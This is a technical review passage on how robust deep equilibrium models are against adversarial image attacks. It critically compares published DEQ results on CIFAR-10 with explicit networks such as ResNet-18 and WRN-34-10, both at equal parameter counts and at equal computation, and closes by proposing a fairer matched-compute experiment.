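Certified robustness requires a bound on the whole network, from pixels to class scores. Monotone DEQs restrict the layer's weights to guarantee a unique fixed point, under a looser condition than contraction. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) notes that these models have a known ℓ2 Lipschitz bound, which can be used to prove that no input change within a given limit alters the decision. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep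 Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo et al., 2023) connects DEQs with other Lipschitz-bounded designs. The better of two such methods certified 56% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14), but only 11% at a limit of 1.

Certified training can also handle ℓ∞ limits by replacing each pixel with an interval and training on the worst class scores that the resulting bounds allow. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) showed that for a suitably restricted DEQ these bounds are themselves a unique fixed point. The best model in *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) had 50.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255. It classified 37.9% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.3% and 37.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, certified accuracy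 was 17.8% at 1/255 and 5.6% at 8/255.

Randomized smoothing works with any DEQ and scales to ImageNet. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates an ℓ2 radius within which that answer is very unlikely to change. In *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) certified 45% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 33% of ImageNet images at 1.0, with 99.9% confidence for each certificate. Starting each solve from the fixed points of earlier noisy copies cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 12.9 to 2.6 seconds with almost no loss of certified accuracy. However, covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Gao and colleagues certified at most 15% of images even at 1.5.

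## Comparison with explicit networks of equal size and compute

Most experiments on adversarially trained DEQs compare one DEQ with another. Anyone choosing an architecture also needs to know whether an explicit network would do better with the same training.

### The 2022 comparison at equal parameter counts

Yang, Pang and Liu compared networks with similar parameter counts. They paired DEQ-Large with ResNet-18 (about 10 million parameters each) and DEQ-XL with WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10), a much wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18 (about 48 million each). All four accuracy figures are for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The DEQs classify from the average of their states, and each DEQ figure is the lowest accuracy across several versions of the attack.

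| Model | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
| DEQ-Large | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |

The study calls the DEQs' robustness "competitive or stronger", but its results support only "competitive". In the worst case, DEQ-Large trails ResNet-18 by 1.39 points and DEQ-XL trails WRN-34-10 by 0.49. Their clean accuracy is also lower, by 2.85 and 4.90 points. A DEQ leads in only one robustness comparison, where DEQ-XL has 54.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-10 lowers the same model's accuracy to 51.70%, so the higher figure shows only that AutoAttack failed on some images where a simpler attack succeeded. A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues, a team with the same lead author, wrote that the DEQs of 2022 still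 fall behind their explicit counterparts.

The gap is much wider when the DEQs' predictions come from their final state, as they normally do. Worst-case accuracy is then 37.27% for DEQ-Large and 43.97% for DEQ-XL, 11 and 8 points below the explicit networks. Averaging the states is legitimate, since it adds almost no computation. But the comparison uses the best of three readout methods for the DEQs and only the ordinary output for the explicit networks.

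### The 2023 comparison

Yang, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for DEQ-Large and added TRADES. The next table separates the models that need extra computation for entropy updates at test time from those that don't. Robust accuracy is the lower of the PGD-10 and AutoAttack results, except for ResNet-18 with TRADES, which has only an AutoAttack figure. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points from the ResNet-18 trained the same way.

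| Training | Model | Extra test-time computation | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean difference | Robust difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | ResNet-18 | No | 82.52 | 48.51 | | |
| PGD-AT | DEQ, unmodified | No | 77.89 | 47.58 | −4.63 | −0.93 |
| PGD-AT | DEQ, random-state loss | No | 78.93 | 48.09 | −3.59 | −0.42 |
| PGD-AT | DEQ, entropy updates | Yes | 77.51 | 49.31 | −5.01 | +0.80 |
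| PGD-AT | DEQ, both | Yes | 80.63 | 43.79 | −1.89 | −4.72 |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | No | 81.47 | 49.14 | | |
| TRADES | DEQ, unmodified | No | 74.92 | 50.33 | −6.55 | +1.19 |
| TRADES | DEQ, random-state loss | No | 77.64 | 49.64 | −3.83 | +0.50 |
| TRADES | DEQ, entropy updates | Yes | 73.80 | 50.52 | −7.67 | +1.38 |
| TRADES | DEQ, both | Yes | 78.89 | 51.50 | −2.58 | +2.36 |

Yang, Li and colleagues say that their methods let DEQs outperform strong explicit baselines, but with TRADES the unmodified DEQ was already 1.19 points ahead of ResNet-18. Adding only the random-state loss cut that lead to 0.50 points, though it recovered 2.72 points of clean accuracy. Only combining both methods widened the lead substantially, to 2.36 points. That model runs about eight times slower at test time, and no one has tested its entropy updates with an end-to-end attack.

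Under PGD-AT, no DEQ matched ResNet-18 without extra test-time computation. The case that DEQs do better at normal inference speed therefore depends on the two TRADES models. Switching from PGD-AT to TRADES raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 0.63 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.05. For the unmodified DEQ, the same switch raised robust accuracy by 2.75 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.97. The DEQ may just have traded more clean accuracy for robustness. A ResNet-18 with a heavier TRADES penalty might have done the same, but the study doesn't include one.

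### What the lost clean accuracy is worth

All the DEQs in the table are less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images. Whether a gain in robustness makes up for this depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of the inputs are attacks, and the rest are clean, overall accuracy is

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy.

A DEQ that is c points less accurate than the explicit network on clean images and r points more accurate on attacked ones has higher overall accuracy only if the fraction of attacked inputs, a, is greater than c/(c + r). For the unmodified DEQ with TRADES, this threshold is 6.55/7.74, or about 85%. The threshold rises to 88% with the random-state loss. It falls to 52% with both methods, provided that the 51.50% figure is correct.

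Few systems face attacks on most of their inputs, so ResNet-18 is usually the better choice on these figures, even if the DEQ's robustness lead is real. Where an attacker controls nearly every input, a small lead in robust accuracy could matter more, but so would the reliability of the measurement, and the leads of 0.50 and 1.19 points come from single training runs.

### How fair the comparisons are

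Neither DEQ study trained its own explicit networks. The PGD-AT figures for ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 come from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, who examined the training details of more than 20 earlier studies and looked for a good standard recipe. The TRADES figure comes from Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. The recipes for the two kinds of network differ in several ways:

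| Setting | ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10, PGD-AT | DEQ-Large, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | None |
| Batch size | 128 | 96 |
| Epochs | 110 | 210, including pretraining |
| Training attack | PGD-10 | PGD-10 |

The choice of optimizer alone could more than explain the gap between the architectures. When Pang, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with Adam instead of SGD, clean accuracy rose slightly to 83.20%, but accuracy fell from 53.58% to 48.87% under PGD-10 and from 48.51% to 44.04% under AutoAttack. Against that ResNet-18, the DEQ-Large of 2022 would lead by about three points instead of trailing by more than one. The Adam run used a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the DEQ's, so it does not quite match the DEQ's training recipe.

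Weight decay also affects the comparison, since Pang, Yang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. DEQ-Large used no weight decay because the usual value had made its training fail. DEQs may therefore be inherently at least as robust as ResNets, but trained with a poor recipe that lowers their measured robustness.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a robust classifier now should train each architecture with the recipe that works best for it, and a DEQ's intolerance of weight decay is then a disadvantage. The published results are better suited to that choice than to testing whether equilibrium helps robustness, because the optimizer confounds that test.

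The explicit baselines could also be improved. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain labels, raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.73 points to 49.24%. This gain is larger than the 0.50-point lead of the DEQ trained with TRADES and the random-state loss, although label smoothing might add less to a ResNet-18 that already uses TRADES.

Among explicit networks of similar size, DenseNet-121 is stronger than ResNet-18. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and its usual CIFAR version has about 7 million parameters, fewer than DEQ-Large. When Pang, Yang and colleagues trained it with plain PGD-AT, it reached 85.38% clean accuracy, 56.22% under PGD-10 and 51.58% under AutoAttack. The best DEQ-Large, with TRADES, both added methods and eight times slower inference, reached 78.89% clean accuracy and 51.50% under AutoAttack.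 The smaller explicit network had therefore matched the best DEQ's robustness three years earlier, with over six points more clean accuracy.

The difference in attacks probably favors the DEQs in this comparison. Backpropagation gives the true gradient of a ResNet, but the attacks on DEQs used approximate gradients, so the DEQ figures are looser upper limits on robustness. The PGD-10 attack on the explicit networks also used five random restarts per image, which gave it more chances to succeed. Yang, Pang and Liu mention no restarts for the DEQs, though they tried many more kinds of gradient.

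Pang, Yang and colleagues also checked ResNet-18 with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. The model kept 53.34% accuracy, above the 48.51% under AutoAttack, so there was no sign that the gradients were misleading. Neither DEQ study used RayS.

All these results are for CIFAR-10 at a single perturbation limit. Yang, Pang and Liu say they lacked the time for adversarial training on ImageNet, and the 2023 study also left larger benchmarks to future work. Differences of one or two points on one dataset are weak evidence of a general difference between the two families of networks.

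### Why equal parameters mean unequal computation

Because a DEQ reuses its layer at every iteration, matching the parameter counts gives it much more computation than an explicit network.

McCallum and colleagues explain why DEQs can beat explicit networks of the same size. A single repeated layer can reproduce any network of N layers in at most N steps, if its state is large enough to hold all of that network's hidden states. If the repeated layer has as many parameters as the whole network, it can also run for more than N steps, which makes the model effectively deeper. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a reversible DEQ with 5 million parameters reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a ResNet-101 with 40 million. The smaller parameter count is an advantage when storage for the weights is scarce, but McCallum and colleagues acknowledge that their model can take longer to run than comparable explicit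 ones.

The size of the difference can be estimated from the architectures. A convolution uses each of its weights once at every position in its output. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, the output has 1,024 positions in the first stage but only 16 in the last, where most of the weights are. All the layers together perform about 0.56 billion multiplications per image, or about 50 per weight.

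DEQ-Large follows a similar pattern. From one of its four feature maps to the next, the number of positions falls to a quarter and the number of channels doubles, so a convolution within the map has four times as many weights. The number of weights in the four maps is therefore in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 : 64, and the average number of uses per weight is

(1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64 + 64 × 16) / 85 ≈ 48.

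If nearly all of the 10 million parameters belong to the repeated layer, applying it once takes about 0.48 billion multiplications, almost as many as a full pass through ResNet-18. A prediction needs 8 to 13 applications, depending on whether the answer comes from a solver state or from the final state after the five unrolled steps. The total is 4 to 6 billion multiplications, 7 to 11 times as many as ResNet-18 needs. The true figure may be somewhat lower because some parameters are in the classification head, but Broyden's method also adds arithmetic.

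The following table applies the same method to the other networks, all trained with PGD-AT. The DEQ accuracies are those of the 2022 models.

| Model | Multiplications per prediction (billions, estimated) | Clean (%) | Robust, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 82.52 | 48.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.9 | 85.38 | 51.58 |
| DEQ-Large | 4–6 | 79.67 | 47.12 |
| WRN-34-10 | 6.7 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
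| DEQ-XL | 19–30 | 81.17 | 51.70 |

WRN-34-10 is a closer match for DEQ-Large in computation than ResNet-18 is. Its robust accuracy is about five points higher than DEQ-Large's, and its clean accuracy is more than six points higher. It also slightly exceeds the 51.50% robust accuracy of the best DEQ-Large of 2023, whose entropy updates raise the computation per prediction to roughly 55 to 90 times that of ResNet-18. However, WRN-34-10 has nearly five times as many parameters as DEQ-Large and uses more memory during training. DEQ-XL uses about three to four and a half times as much computation as WRN-34-10 and is no more robust.

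Multiplication counts don't translate exactly into running time. Sato and Iiduka say DEQs are 2.5 to 3 times slower than their explicit counterparts, a smaller gap than the one estimated here. But that range comes from early comparisons with networks much deeper than ResNet-18, such as ResNet-101.

### The cost of training

Yang, Li and colleagues measured a speed of 30.2 images per second for PGD-AT on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, all 210 epochs of DEQ-Large's training would take about four days (97 hours). This is an upper limit, because it assumes that pretraining also included attacks. For TRADES, the limit is just over five days, or about four days with the random-state loss.

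The same arithmetic gives an estimate of ResNet-18's training time. Each image in PGD-10 training needs 11 forward and backward passes, and a backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward one. Counting multiplications and additions separately, this comes to about 37 billion operations per image. Counted the same way, DEQ-Large's measured speed corresponds to roughly 7 trillion operations per second on the card. If the card ran an explicit network at 7 to 10 trillion operations per second, the 110-epoch recipe would take between five and eight hours.

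DEQ-Large therefore takes more than ten times as long to train as a ResNet-18 that does slightly better under PGD-AT. About half of that ratio comes from the longer schedule. WRN-34-10 would need 67 to 91 hours for its 110 epochs, about the same as DEQ-Large, so it is a reasonable match in training time as well as in computation per prediction. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, but DEQ-Large would still take longer to train than ResNet-18.

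Faster DEQs would change the comparison. In Sato and Iiduka's tests on clean images, an ordinary multiscale DEQ took 508 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass during training. Their Lipschitz version with L = 1.0 took 129 milliseconds and was 1.8 points less accurate. Adversarial training consists almost entirely of such passes, so most of the time saved should carry over if the solver still converges quickly on attacked images. DEQ-Large would then train in about a day. The effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

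### Explicit networks have moved on

The baselines in both DEQ comparisons used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. By 2022, stronger explicit networks were also trained on synthetic images. Pang, Lin and colleagues added a million images generated by a diffusion model and reached the top ranks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. A DEQ that narrowly beats a ResNet-18 trained on the original images is therefore not close to the best robustness explicit networks can achieve.

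More data could help DEQs too, but neither DEQ study used generated images, and DEQs' slow training would make adding them time-consuming. At 30.2 images per second, DEQ-Large would take more than nine hours to complete one adversarial pass over a million images. By the estimates above, ResNet-18 would take between one and one and a half hours.

Pang, Lin and colleagues also changed the loss, which bears on the DEQs' low clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training pushes the network to give the same class probabilities everywhere around a training image. They argue that this makes the network too smooth, because the true probabilities can change slightly from point to point, and that it is one cause of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Their alternative trains the network to match the true probabilities at each point. These are unknown for real photographs, but they show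 that a distance-based loss on the original label can be used instead, within a bound that depends only on the data. In practice, they replace the KL divergence, the usual measure of disagreement between predictions, with the squared error.

This small change would work with any classifier, including a DEQ. If it recovered some of the 6.55 points of clean accuracy by which DEQ-Large trails ResNet-18 under TRADES, the trade-off would look much better. But ResNet-18 could be trained with the same loss, so the gap might not shrink.

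### A matched-compute test

A better experiment would compare DEQ-Large with several explicit networks, each matched to it in a different way. The most important, which neither study includes, is an explicit network that applies the same layer 13 times. Like a DEQ, it would reuse its weights and receive the image at every step. But it would have no solver, and ordinary backpropagation through all 13 steps would give its true gradient.

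| Explicit network | Parameters compared with DEQ-Large | Computation per prediction | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer applied 13 times | Equal | About equal | Whether solving for an equilibrium helps |
| ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 | Similar or fewer | Much less | Whether the extra computation pays off |
| WRN-34-10 | Nearly five times as many | About equal | Whether reusing weights is a good way to spend it |

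The network in the first row would be easy to build because DEQ pretraining already uses a shallower version of it. Training it would take more memory than training the DEQ. If memory ran out, reducing the batch size would be better than applying its layer fewer times, because the network would then no longer match the DEQ in compute.

Every network should get the same number of trials for choosing its optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. The researchers should also train each one with several TRADES penalty weights and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If one network's curve lies above another's, it is more robust at any level of clean accuracy, which a single point from each network can't show. All the networks should use the same data and the same label smoothing, if any.

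Differences this small make repeated runs essential. If robust accuracy varied by 0.8 points between runs, as it did in some of the experiments on small DEQs, averaging five runs of each network would give the difference a standard error of about half a point, enough to detect a gap of 1.5 points with some confidence. Five runs of DEQ-Large at one setting would take about 20 days on a single RTX 3090, so a full set of trade-off curves would need several cards or a faster solver.

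The evaluation should include AutoAttack, as well as attacks that differentiate through the DEQ's whole solve so that its gradient is as accurate as those of the explicit networks. If the DEQ uses entropy updates, the explicit networks should get equal compute at test time, which could be used for the same kind of image updates or for averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. A second dataset, such as CIFAR-100, would show whether the ranking is specific to CIFAR-10.

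The network that applies its layer a fixed number of times would be the most informative comparison. If it were as robust as the DEQ, the equilibrium's only benefit would be saving memory, and researchers could study robustness in a model that is much easier to attack correctly. If the DEQ were clearly more robust under equally strong attacks, that would be the first good evidence that solving for a fixed point improves a classifier's robustness.
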